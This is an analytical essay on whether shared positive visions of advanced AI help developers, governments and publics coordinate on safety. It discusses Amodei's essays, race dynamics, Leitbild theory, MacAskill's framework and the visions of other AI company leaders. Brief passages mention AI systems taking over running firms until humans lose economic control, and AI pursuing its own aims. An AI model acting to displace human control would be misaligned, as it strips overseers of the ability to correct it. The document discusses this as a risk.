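# Positive visions of a future with advanced AI as means of coordination and motivation

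## What a positive vision of AI is and what it is supposed to do

A positive vision of AI is a description of a desirable future with advanced artificial intelligence, meant to guide or motivate what people do now. "Advanced AI" has no fixed definition. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He means systems that outperform leading human experts in most fields and can work on a task by themselves for days or weeks. Others use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

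Some company leaders, research institutes and independent writers argue that positive visions are useful for AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. They say developers, governments and the public will not act together on safety unless they share an idea of the good future they are heading for. A positive vision becomes a shared picture when several parties accept it and each knows that the others do.

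Two independent writers, Rudolf and Florence, describe a typical vision in which AI assistants handle tax forms and parcel returns, everyone has expert advice and a personal tutor, medicine tackles the causes of death one by one, and people whose needs are met spend their time on crafts, games and one another. This is an end-state vision, meaning that it describes what the good future contains. A process vision specifies fair rules or options that should stay open, and leaves the final result undecided. For example, it might include a rule that people must always be able to reverse a large decision about AI.

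### Forecasts, scenarios, blueprints and advertisements

A forecast states what its author thinks will happen, and it succeeds if the event happens, whether or not anyone welcomes it. Amodei made a forecast in 2024 when he said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. But most of his essay consists of what he calls guesses about how the world might look "if everything goes right", a condition a forecaster should not assume.

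A scenario follows one possible course of events, good or bad, to see where it leads. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay expressing its writer's personal views and not the company's, describes a firm whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and manufacture goods better than people can. Human managers only slow the firm down, so competition gives its owners a reason to let the AI systems run it. If the same happens everywhere, people lose control of the economy. The writer does not recommend this future and worries that many in the industry silently expect it.

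A blueprint is a design for a whole society that its supporters use to plan and judge political action. The classic example is Plato's *Republic*, with its fixed classes of rulers, soldiers and producers, which was a main target of the philosopher Karl Popper's attack on utopian politics. A positive vision does not need such a plan. In *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008), an imagined future being tells present-day readers that it can give them "no blueprint", timetable or roadmap, only its assurance that a much better life is possible.

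An advertisement describes the future in order to sell something in the present. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion market for its products while preparing to sell shares to the public. That figure is also a positive picture of the future, meant for investors. The boundary between vision and advertisement is the hardest of these to police, since the same company, and sometimes the same person, produces both. Amodei gave the risk of sounding like a propagandist as one reason he had said so little about AI's benefits. One rough test is whether the text commits its author to a sacrifice, such as delaying a release, which advertisements seldom do.

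### Motivation and coordination

Supporters say a positive vision of AI can motivate people and help them coordinate, and Amodei describes both functions. He wants an outcome that leaves everyone better off, "something to rally people to rise above their squabbles", and he adds that fear is "not enough: we need hope as well". Hope motivates by making a person willing to make sacrifices, such as a researcher who takes lower pay to work on safety or a voter who accepts slower growth. Coordination involves several parties, each of which comes to expect the same conduct from the others and acts on that expectation.

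A vision can motivate people without coordinating them, or the reverse. Suppose engineers at two rival companies read the same essay about AI curing cancer, and it moves them all to work harder. If each group concludes that the cure will come soonest if its own company builds the system first, the essay has made the race between them worse. Now suppose the two companies publicly sign a dry statement about a future in which people can still inspect and switch off every AI system in use. The statement inspires no one, but it can coordinate the companies. Each has seen the other sign, and provided that a company would suffer for breaking its word, each can expect the other to hold back a system that nobody can inspect.

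The source of a person's motivation also doesn't determine what they do with it. Rudolf and Florence mention that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has credited his interest in AI to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the danger of building it.

Coordination also depends on whether people know that others have seen the vision. Conn (2018), in *Planning for Existential Hope*, quotes Allison Duettmann, founder of the website existentialhope.com, who wanted the site to "generate common knowledge" and so help people coordinate. In the strict sense, common knowledge is something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone else knows, and so on. If a million people each read and like a hopeful essay in private, they may all become more motivated, but they gain no new reason to expect anything of one another.

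### What joint action would ask of developers, governments and publics

A single developer's duties are fairly settled. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), they include testing a system's safety and security while building it, studying its likely social effects before release, delaying release until the evidence is good enough, and abandoning projects that fail. If developers are to act together, rivals must do the same, so they need shared tests, agreed limits and some way to check compliance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outside inspectors with much the same access as employees, and asked companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.

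Governments have a role because competitors cannot lawfully agree on everything they might want to, and because a voluntary promise binds only those who make it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. States would also have to reach agreements with one another, and it is difficult to verify that a rival state is complying. In a July 2026 letter, employees of the leading AI companies asked the United States to support an international effort to develop the tools for this. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague.

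Members of the public, who neither build nor license AI systems, can contribute political support by voting for rules that may delay products, medicines and growth, and by being patient when the delay comes. Amodei acknowledges the harm delay can do in the same essay where he asks for a slower pace, writing that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He also lists more time for public deliberation as a benefit of slowing down, so the public's role includes helping to decide how society uses the technology.

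### Why competing developers may cut safety work

Safety work takes money and time, and it rules out some profitable products. Askell and colleagues explain that the first company to develop a technology may secure patents or trade secrets, win customers who then find it hard to switch, and hire scarce researchers before its rivals do. A company that spends six extra months on tests gives a less careful rival more time to gain these advantages first.

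In most industries, companies are also under pressure to make safe products, because buyers avoid dangerous goods, courts award damages and regulators intervene. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are weaker in AI. A customer can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it, much as a car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its driver. These pressures sometimes fail in older industries too. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing hid the plane's limitations, and people died as a result.

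*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalises this idea by modelling several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. According to its abstract, each team has an incentive to finish first, skimping on precautions if necessary, and more teams or more enmity between them can increase the danger.

All this assumes that moving faster brings a real advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that the advantage may be small or absent, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and from the market's reaction to it, and they present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. Developers now talk as if the advantage were large. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complains that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards, and says that its pause in training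 and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026 came at "a real competitive cost". The employees' letter of July 2026, which had 1,224 signatures and which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes the same pressure on countries as on companies.

A coordination problem is a situation in which each party would gain from joint action but will act only if it expects the others to. For example, two laboratories might both prefer to test their new models for three more months. They will wait if each trusts the other to wait, but if either has doubts, both will release. The laboratories want the same things in both cases, and only their expectations differ. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a harder problem in its headline. In a prisoner's dilemma, each laboratory would do better by racing even if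 it were certain that the others would wait. A vision that changes only what rivals expect of one another could solve the first problem but not the second.

Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make cooperation between developers more likely: trust, large gains from mutual cooperation, small losses for a company that holds back when others do not, small gains from exploiting others' restraint, and large losses if nobody cooperates. A positive vision most directly affects how much developers think they would gain from cooperating. It might also build some trust, but it does not protect a company that slows down alone.

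People who all want to cooperate still have to settle on the same terms. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term *focal point* for an outcome that stands out enough for people to converge on it without a binding agreement. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station and have no phones may both go to the big clock, even if it is a poor place to wait, because each guesses that the other will think of it. A positive vision could help rivals in the same way if something in it is simple and prominent. The principle that people must remain in control of the future might qualify, while a long essay on everything from neuroscience to world peace contains many ideas that rivals could converge on but none that stands out. A plain commitment can also be a focal point, and rivals can match it without first adopting each other's idea of a good future. After Amodei promised to admit embedded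 evaluators, Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, as Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

### A short history

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the first version of "Letter from Utopia" around 2006 and published it in 2008. The letter's imagined writer urges humanity to lengthen life, expand the mind and raise well-being, but declines to give political advice. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) then introduced the term "existential hope" for the chance of an event that greatly increases the future's expected value, meaning the value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. The origin of life may have been such an event. The opposite is an existential catastrophe, which destroys a large fraction of that expected value. The term soon took on the everyday sense of hope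 as well. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had worked mainly on dangers, ended 2018 with what Conn called a message of existential hope. It also promoted worldbuilding, the creation of a detailed and consistent imaginary world, as a way for communities to explore the future they want. *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) describes a workshop in San Francisco that year where participants drafted short scenarios, including one with flying electric bicycles over the countryside.

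Rudolf and Florence complained that visions of AI's benefits had shrunk as the technology got closer, partly because people in policy work did not want to look weird. From 2024, the heads of AI companies, including Amodei, filled some of the gap with long essays. In January 2026 Amodei followed his with "The Adolescence of Technology", a 20,000-word essay on the risks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings.

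### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the claim is that developers, governments and publics will not act together on safety without a shared picture of the future, however frightened they are. Conn comes close to this in writing that society "must first determine" what its collective future should be. Cave (2026) leans the same way in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, arguing that averting apocalypse is not enough and that people also need visions of utopia, although he is concerned more with human flourishing than with agreements between rivals. The weak form is that a shared picture makes joint action more likely, faster or more durable than law, fear and self-interest would alone.

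The strong form would be false if AI developers or governments accepted effective common limits while openly disagreeing about the future they wanted. No number of such cases would refute the weak form, but its supporters need to show that people who share a positive vision make greater sacrifices, or reach agreement sooner, than people who face the same danger without one.

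## The case that AI safety needs a shared picture of a good outcome

Supporters of positive visions seldom set out their reasoning step by step. Different writers supply different parts of it, and in its strongest form the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers, governments and publics can make advanced AI safe only by accepting costs together, over several years.
2. Fear does not sustain that effort, because frightened people freeze, give up or turn on one another. They keep going when they have something good to hope for.
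3. Planners need a goal, because they judge a present decision by reasoning backwards from the outcome they want.
4. Rivals will compromise only if they can see an outcome that leaves all of them better off.
5. Avoiding a catastrophe does not by itself produce a good future, so people who agree only on what to avoid have not agreed on where to go.
6. Only a shared picture of a good outcome can supply the hope, the goal and the visible common gain.
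7. Therefore developers, governments and publics will not act together on AI safety without a shared picture.

Amodei relies mainly on hope and the common gain. Rudolf and Florence also appeal to hope, and add that people need a goal. That goal is the main concern of *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an article in The Gradient by Joel Lehman, a machine learning researcher who used to work at OpenAI, and Amanda Ngo, a coach and former product manager. *Introducing Better Futures*, by the philosopher William MacAskill (2025), argues only that survival is not enough. None of these writers argues at any length that nothing else could serve the same purpose as a shared picture, though the strong claim depends on this.

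### Hope as a remedy for fear

Amodei says he talks mostly about risks and will probably continue to. He wrote about benefits because he thinks people need an inspiring vision as well as "a plan to fight fires". In *The Adolescence of Technology* he added that both accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and AI safety advocates had failed to provide such a vision.

He gave four reservations about writing on benefits. One was the worry about sounding like a propagandist. Another was that market forces will deliver many of the benefits whatever he writes, while the risks depend heavily on what people do, so he can make more difference by focusing on risks. He also dislikes grandiosity, and thinks it dangerous for company leaders to talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. Finally, he thinks "sci-fi" talk of uploaded minds and space exploration puts most people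 off and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable.

Amodei's reservation about leverage limits what his own essay can achieve. If markets will produce new medicines anyway, the essay isn't needed to bring them about, and it helps safety only if its readers then do more about the risks. His reservation about science fiction raises doubt about whether a vision can be shared at all, since a picture that thrills a small group of enthusiasts may repel the voters and officials whose help they need. Amodei admits that some readers may not want the world he describes, because it reflects values and political choices that not everyone accepts.

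Rudolf and Florence complain that visions of AI's benefits have shrunk, partly because people fear looking weird. They also point to changes in AI safety work, where those who thought extinction likely concentrated on preventing it and rapid technical progress drew others into concrete machine learning research. At DeepMind and OpenAI, which began with enormous ambitions, the concerns of a large corporation, or of profit and products, took over. The accelerationists stayed optimistic, but Rudolf and Florence find that they imagine nothing beyond highly valued start-ups.

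They also worry that gloomy predictions can be self-fulfilling, as in the myth of Oedipus. After a prophecy that Oedipus would kill his father, his father ordered the baby's death. The child survived, grew up without knowing who his father was, and killed him in a chance meeting on the road. They suggest that warnings about AI may similarly attract talented people to the technology, or that AI systems may learn to behave badly from text containing predictions that they will.

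The myth shows that a bad response to a warning can cause the harm it warned of, but a hopeful prophecy would not necessarily have saved the father. If AI systems do learn how to behave from what people write about them, hopeful stories could improve their behavior without persuading any government or company. That would be a reason to publish such stories, but it is unrelated to coordination.

Rudolf and Florence themselves give evidence against the idea that people need a hopeful picture to keep going. They write that the direction of progress was obvious for most of the past few centuries because the miseries of poverty and the horrors of totalitarianism drove people so powerfully. On their account, rich countries became complacent as those evils receded. If so, people can work for generations against harms they know well, a point close to Popper's objection to utopian politics. Hope may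 still add to their effort, which would support the weak claim, and experiments can test whether it does. The strong claim holds only if fear reliably fails to sustain effort, so that people who dread a disaster stop working before they have made AI safe.

### Reasoning backwards from a goal

Lehman and Ngo doubt that society can handle AI by "mitigating harms" alone, because a new technology changes the institutions people are trying to protect, and people then have to decide what they valued in those institutions. Schools are their main example. A school that bans AI from student essays, or uses it to raise its graduation rate, leaves its idea of education unchanged. Lehman and Ngo think the school should ask what education is for. If the answer is critical thinking, an AI tutor that questions a student at length might measure it better than a standardised test.

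Their treatment of autonomy, a person's ability to run their own life, shows how planning backwards would work:

- **Impact.** Developers start with the result they want, which is that people feel empowered and achieve their goals. Psychologists already have surveys that measure this.
- **Usage.** They then ask which uses of AI lead to that result. Surveys might show, for instance, that people feel less autonomous when AI takes over tasks they find meaningful.
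- **Behaviour.** Next they work out how a system would have to act to encourage the better uses, such as asking a learner questions instead of handing over the answer.
- **Capability.** Last, they identify what the system must be able to do, such as judging how skilled the learner is, and they build a test for it.

A company could follow this procedure now, and a written goal would help it, but its rivals would not have to share that goal. Lehman and Ngo accept that philosophers and psychologists have no agreed theory of wellbeing, although they see agreement on many of its ingredients, such as close relationships and engaging work. They also expect no global consensus on what education is for, and they want communities to adapt AI systems to their own values. So their argument is a better case for many local visions than for a single shared one.

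The essay also mostly sets aside competition. Lehman told the podcaster Daniel Filan that it was "putting aside the market dynamics" that might make a good alternative hard to realise. The essay does list the profit motive among the forces that work against positive visions, but responds that social movements have to start somewhere and that some succeed. That is a fair reason to try, and it fairly states the weak claim.

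A goal can also mislead planners when they want the outcome badly and know little about how to reach it. Meyer and Kuusi (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, give the example of fusion power. In the early 1950s, energy users saw that engineers could get commercial electricity from fission, using techniques related to those of the fission bomb. They assumed fusion would follow the same path and funded it heavily. Technical experts took the money, although they surely knew that a fusion power station, unlike a bomb, has to hold its fuel at extreme temperature and pressure for a long time. Meyer and Kuusi think the world's energy supply might be much better if the money had gone to solar power, for instance.

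### A gain that rivals can see

Amodei's appeal to a "positive-sum outcome", in which everybody gains, is more directly relevant to coordination. Two companies that each believe the winner will take everything have no reason to compromise, but they gain one if both come to see that careful development would leave each of them better off than a race.

Whether this works depends on which outcome the vision makes more attractive. Suppose that each of two companies expects a gain of 10 if both develop AI carefully, 12 if it races while the other develops carefully, 4 if both race, and 2 if it develops carefully while the other races. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a vision then persuades both companies that the outcome where both develop carefully is worth 13. Each will now develop carefully if it expects the other to, since 13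 is more than 12. They still have to trust each other, but the vision has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem.

Most descriptions of cures and abundance would not have this effect, because they make powerful AI look more valuable whoever builds it. If the vision also adds 3 to the racer's gain, a company can get 15 by racing while its rival waits, so racing is as tempting as before. To change the companies' choice, a vision has to describe a good that they would lose by racing, unlike a medicine that reaches patients either way. Public trust might be such a good if people would reject the products of a reckless race.

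Rudolf and Florence suggest a more literal way AI could help rivals agree. Two countries in a dispute over land could send AI agents to search for the best compromise, simulate the war that would otherwise follow, and enforce the resulting contract. They think many conflicts arise because the sides disagree about who would win, so a reliable simulation would remove a reason to fight. Even if they are right, much of this help would arrive only after somebody had built very capable AI, which is late for the companies and countries racing to build it.

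### The Leitbild in German technology studies

The most detailed theory of how an image of the future coordinates people comes from a 1992 book by the German researchers Meinolf Dierkes, Ute Hoffmann and Lutz Marz, published decades before these essays. They asked how a finished machine comes to reflect the purposes of many different people, and gave the main role to the *Leitbild*, or guiding image. *Technikgenese* (Mauz 2009) explains and criticises their theory.

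Dierkes and his colleagues start from the observation that new technology emerges where several professions meet. An engineer, a chemist and a sales manager each have their own rules for what counts as a good solution, and no higher set of rules covers all three. For their project to succeed, they have to bring three things into line: each person's habits of thought with the joint work, the members of each profession with one another, and the professions with each other. A guiding image helps them in three ways:

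- It combines what people want with what they think they can build, so that they aim at the same thing.
- It gives them similar expectations before they ever meet.
- It stands in for a technical standard while no standard yet exists.

Because a Leitbild is an image as well as a guide, it also makes unfamiliar problems easier to think about, engages people's feelings, and keeps them working together through quarrels and setbacks. Meyer and Kuusi add that people with an effective Leitbild need no central authority to urge or control them. They distinguish it from a vision, which belongs to a particular person or organisation, whereas a Leitbild belongs to nobody and people with quite different visions can follow the same one.

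Dierkes, Hoffmann and Marz illustrated the theory with the histories of the typewriter, the diesel engine and the mobile phone. Marz and Dierkes (1992) list "servant of writing" among the guiding images that shape finished machines. For the typewriter, the phrase combines a wish to write with less labour and a belief about what a mechanism can do. Christopher Sholes, who developed the first commercially successful typewriter, was a newspaperman, and Remington, which began manufacturing it in 1873, made guns. According to the theory, an image like this lets people from such different trades judge a new key or lever by whether it serves writing, long before they know what the finished machine will look like.

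Dierkes applied the idea to AI at a symposium of German engineers in September 1992. In his chapter of *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Cremers, Seetzen and Wachsmuth, 1994), he argues that AI continued to fascinate people after so many disappointing results because wishes and technical prospects keep reinforcing each other. Researchers pursue a vision, produce a prototype that fulfils a small part of it, and take the prototype as proof that the rest is possible. He concedes that his evidence is fairly narrow and comes from fields remote from AI.

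Mauz finds the evidence weak even in those fields. Dierkes and his colleagues chose three famous successes and traced them backwards, and a researcher who looks for a guiding idea behind a success will nearly always find one. They acknowledge that most innovations fail but examine no failures, whose inventors may have had equally stirring images. Mauz also objects that the theory is circular, because a Leitbild is supposed to create consensus, yet an idea becomes a Leitbild only when enough people already agree on it. Her interviews with developers of the Care-O-bot robot strengthened her doubts. The sociologist Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer (2012), in *Scenarios as Patterns of Orientation*, likewise found a lack of reliable knowledge about how ideas of the future influence innovation.

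Even if the theory is right, it explains how people with different training cooperate to build something they all want, whereas safety requires competing AI companies to hold back. These companies arguably already have a Leitbild, or guiding image, in powerful AI itself, which helps explain why thousands of researchers work towards it without anybody directing them. Dierkes observes that people who look in the same direction also jointly rule out looking elsewhere, so a strong image of AI-made abundance could make a slower route harder to consider.

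Dierkes and his colleagues also say that people can shape a shared picture, or Leitbild, but never simply "make" one, because it influences only those who have adopted it as their own. A company leader can publish a vision, but rivals and voters may not adopt it. The theory explains little about why some ideas spread while others disappear.

### Why survival may not be enough

MacAskill instead asks how to do the most good for the long-run future. He divides the task into *Surviving*, which means avoiding catastrophes such as extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and *Flourishing*, which means improving the future people get if they avoid such catastrophes. He measures Surviving as a probability, S, and Flourishing as a fraction, F, of the value of the best future people could feasibly reach. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth roughly nothing, the expected value of the future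 is S × F.

For illustration, he assumes numbers close to his own views: an 80% chance of survival, and a surviving future that is 10% as good as it could be. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise S from 0.8 to 1, a gain of 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the value of the best future. Making the surviving future as good as possible would instead raise F from 0.1 to 1, a gain of 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. With these numbers, raising F from 0.1 to only 0.125 would be worth as much as removing all risk of catastrophe.

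The result depends heavily on the estimates. The ratio of the gain from Flourishing to the gain from Surviving is S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S), which exceeds 1 only when S is larger than F. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of survival, and expects a surviving future to be half as good as possible, gets a ratio of one quarter, so for that person survival is the bigger problem. The calculation also compares complete solutions to the two problems, and nobody has a complete solution to either. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is that people may not be able to do much to improve Flourishing, so he places Flourishing only in the same range of priority as Surviving.

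MacAskill thinks most people neglect Flourishing because failure there is easy to miss. Someone asked to imagine utopia may describe present society without its worst flaws and with more of what people now want. He suspects that such a world, though wonderful, might still fall far short of the best that people could achieve.

This is a serious reason to think about good outcomes as well as bad ones, but it gives little support to the strong claim. Developers and governments could agree on strict safety rules without any shared picture, survive, and then drift into a mediocre future. MacAskill's complaint would be that safety was not enough. He also doesn't want them to settle on an end-state vision. He thinks people should assume they have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and that committing to a particular one now would be "a great mistake". He prefers a process vision, in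 which society keeps many options open and makes large decisions carefully.

### What the strong claim would require

The arguments from hope, planning and common gain each support the weak claim, that a vision may help people persist, choose a direction or notice a mutually beneficial deal. To support the strong claim, that AI safety needs a shared vision, its supporters would have to show that the alternatives fail. They would have to show that rivals could not agree in response to a visible danger, even when each knows that the others see it too. They would also have to show that laws, inspections and penalties fail, or that governments can't adopt them until people share a positive vision.

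To have caused the cooperation, the shared picture would also have to come before it. Companies that spend years under common rules may come to want a similar future, and a historian could easily mistake that result for the cause. As with Mauz's criticism of the typewriter and diesel studies, a convincing test would have to include rivals who shared a vision and still failed to cooperate.

Finally, people would have to be able to agree on a picture specific enough to guide them. Lehman and Ngo fear that broad discussions of the future will end in squabbles or in "agreeable but vacuous aspirations". Almost every company can endorse "AI should benefit everyone", because it does not require any of them to delay a product. The companies closest to a release would have the most reason to reject a picture in which people can inspect every powerful system before its release, because it would require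 them to delay.

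## What the leaders of AI companies say a good outcome looks like

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is the longest and most specific of the company leaders' visions. It describes what the world could look like five to ten years after somebody builds powerful AI. He imagines that the computers used to train the AI could run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, on separate problems or together. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

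### How far Amodei thinks AI could speed things up

Dario Amodei doubts that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would transform the world in days. Extra intelligence achieves little where something else is scarce, just as hiring pilots does little for an air force that is short of planes. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Even a very intelligent system could predict a chaotic process only slightly further ahead than people can now. Physical laws limit what engineers can build, and human laws and habits limit what people will accept. Amodei expects AI to get round some of these obstacles in time, for instance by finding ways to replace experiments on live animals with experiments on cells in a dish.

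In biology, he guesses that powerful AI could make major discoveries at least ten times as frequent and deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He thinks that more than half of the field's progress comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a technique such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also come late. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. He doesn't expect a hundredfold increase, because experiments take time and some can't start until others finish.

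From this, Amodei concludes that nearly all natural infectious diseases will be prevented or cured, that cancer deaths may fall by 95% or more, and that people will live to about 150. The lifespan figure has the weakest support. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, and Amodei projects a second doubling. But he acknowledges that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, which is different from slowing ageing.

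He makes the same argument for neuroscience, where he expects cures for most mental illness. He is less confident about poor countries. His "dream scenario" for them is economic growth of 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in five to ten years. From his starting figure of $2,000 a head, that growth would produce about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, or less if the population grows. China's income per head is around $13,000, so the region would come close only after ten years.

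He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy, since it also helps autocrats with propaganda and surveillance. He is vaguest about work. He thinks people can find meaning in things that a machine does better, as amateur athletes already do, but he is less sure how they will earn a living. He says a universal basic income might be a small part of the answer, and that nobody has yet imagined the rest well. This is a serious gap in a vision meant to unite people, because their interests are most likely to clash over how the gains are divided.

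Amodei concedes that not everyone will share the values in his essay, but he says that many attempts to imagine a good world would end up "roughly here". He thinks simple intuitions about fairness, cooperation and autonomy lead to the rule of law and democracy. He worries that some people will refuse AI's benefits and fall behind. He rules out coercing them and hopes that better scientific understanding will win them over. This assumes that most refusals come from misunderstanding rather than a different idea of a good life.

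### What changed in "The Adolescence of Technology"

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Amodei's January 2026 essay as a sequel, written to jar readers and provoke a public debate. He repeats his definition of powerful AI, but now asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million geniuses appeared somewhere in about 2027. He answers that the AI might pursue its own aims, terrorists might use it to kill on a vast scale, a government or company might use it to seize power, it might wreck the labour market, and very rapid progress might have unforeseen effects.

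Amodei also changed his view, or at least his emphasis, on how quickly AI might improve. In 2024 he gave only a footnote to the possibility that AI would build better AI, and thought the effect would be smaller than readers might imagine. By 2026 AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, and he thought one generation of AI might be building the next on its own within a year or two.

His later writing about work is also more pessimistic. In 2024 he expected comparative advantage to keep people employed for a while. Under this principle, two parties gain by trading even if one is better at everything, as long as each specialises in what it does relatively well. In 2026 he argued that the principle starts to fail if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, because dealing with a human worker could then cost more than the worker adds. He repeated a prediction that AI could displace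 half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and called for progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies. He also listed those companies, including his own, among the groups that might misuse AI to gain power.

His description of a good outcome barely changed, and he still thought humanity's odds were good, but he had come to see the years before it as a test that people could fail. In January he called the idea of substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable" and allowed only for a slight moderation, but by September he was asking the industry to slow down.

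### What Altman, Zuckerberg, Suleyman and Hassabis promise

"The singularity" is an old name for the point when machines surpass human abilities and change accelerates beyond recognition. Fortune (2026) credits the futurist Ray Kurzweil with popularising it in a 2005 book, in which he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, says that the takeoff has already started and is "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He expected AI systems to produce new insights in 2026 and robots to do useful work in the physical world perhaps in 2027. He also expected people in the 2030s to still love their families, play games and "swim in lakes". Absolutely Agentic's *WTF is the Gentle Singularity?* quotes this passage with disbelief.

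Altman's plan is to solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to act reliably on what people want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) cheap and widely available. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the AI blogger thezvi thanked Altman for publishing his views but objected that he was reassuring readers about a transition that will go badly by default. A gentle transition does depend on solving alignment, which nobody yet knows how to do. By July 2026, Altman said that for the first time in more than a decade he was thinking about "the next thing" after superintelligence.

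Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wants everyone to have an AI system that knows them well and helps them pursue their own goals. In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he contrasts this with unnamed rivals who would automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output". He expects people's main computers to be glasses that see and hear what the wearer does, a product Meta sells. He values the freedom of individuals to pursue their own aims, which he sees as the source of progress, but he does not explain in the letter how people whose jobs have disappeared would pay for the glasses.

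In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft AI, says the world wants AI that stays controllable and in the service of people. In a commentary that month, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), he recommends systems that excel in a particular domain over a system that can improve itself without end, and says that AI must remain subordinate to humanity forever. One reader who discussed *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong worried that this would rule out any moral concern for AI systems, even if they turned out to have minds.

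Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spoke of "radical abundance" in interviews in 2025. He hopes AI will solve what he calls root-node problems, such as disease and clean energy, whose solutions would make many others possible. He has compared the change to an Industrial Revolution ten times as large and perhaps ten times as fast. He regards the fair distribution of its gains as a political question. He has also called for international bodies modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

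The following table compares the five visions.

| Leader | What is promised | Who decides | How gains are shared | The transition | What is asked of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A century of medical progress in a decade, less poverty, stronger democracy | Democratic governments, with close scrutiny of AI companies | Health campaigns, markets, taxes and philanthropy | Dangerous, with severe job losses | Companies: common legal rules. Autocracies: stop competing |
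| Altman | Abundant intelligence and energy, with family life much as before | Society sets broad limits and users choose within them | Cheap, widely available superintelligence, and policies a richer society can afford | Gradual, though whole classes of jobs go | A public discussion of the limits |
| Zuckerberg | A personal superintelligence for everyone | Each user | Through access to the technology | Decisive by 2030, with new safety concerns | Nothing |
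| Suleyman | Practical benefits for billions of people | Humans, with AI always subordinate | Through useful products in particular fields | Control comes before maximum capability | General restraint |
| Hassabis | Cures, clean energy and radical abundance | Political institutions | Fairly, by political means | Faster than the Industrial Revolution | International standards and joint research |

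Nearly all the leaders promise better health and greater wealth, so their visions look more alike than they are. Amodei describes a "country of geniuses" that could do almost any intellectual work, while Suleyman recommends systems confined to particular fields. Companies following these two visions would build different systems and need different rules. Zuckerberg even defines his vision by what he says is wrong with his competitors' visions. These texts help a company stand out, which is roughly the opposite of giving rivals a focal point for coordination.

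### The entente strategy

Amodei goes further than the other leaders in saying how states should behave towards one another. He calls his proposal an "entente strategy", a name he takes from a paper by the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. It has four steps:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, builds powerful AI quickly, and keeps chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries.
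2. It uses its lead in AI to gain military superiority.
3. It offers the benefits of AI to a widening group of countries that support its strategy of promoting democracy.
4. The remaining adversaries become so isolated that they do better by accepting the same bargain, and give up competing.

He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. If all goes well, he expects an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

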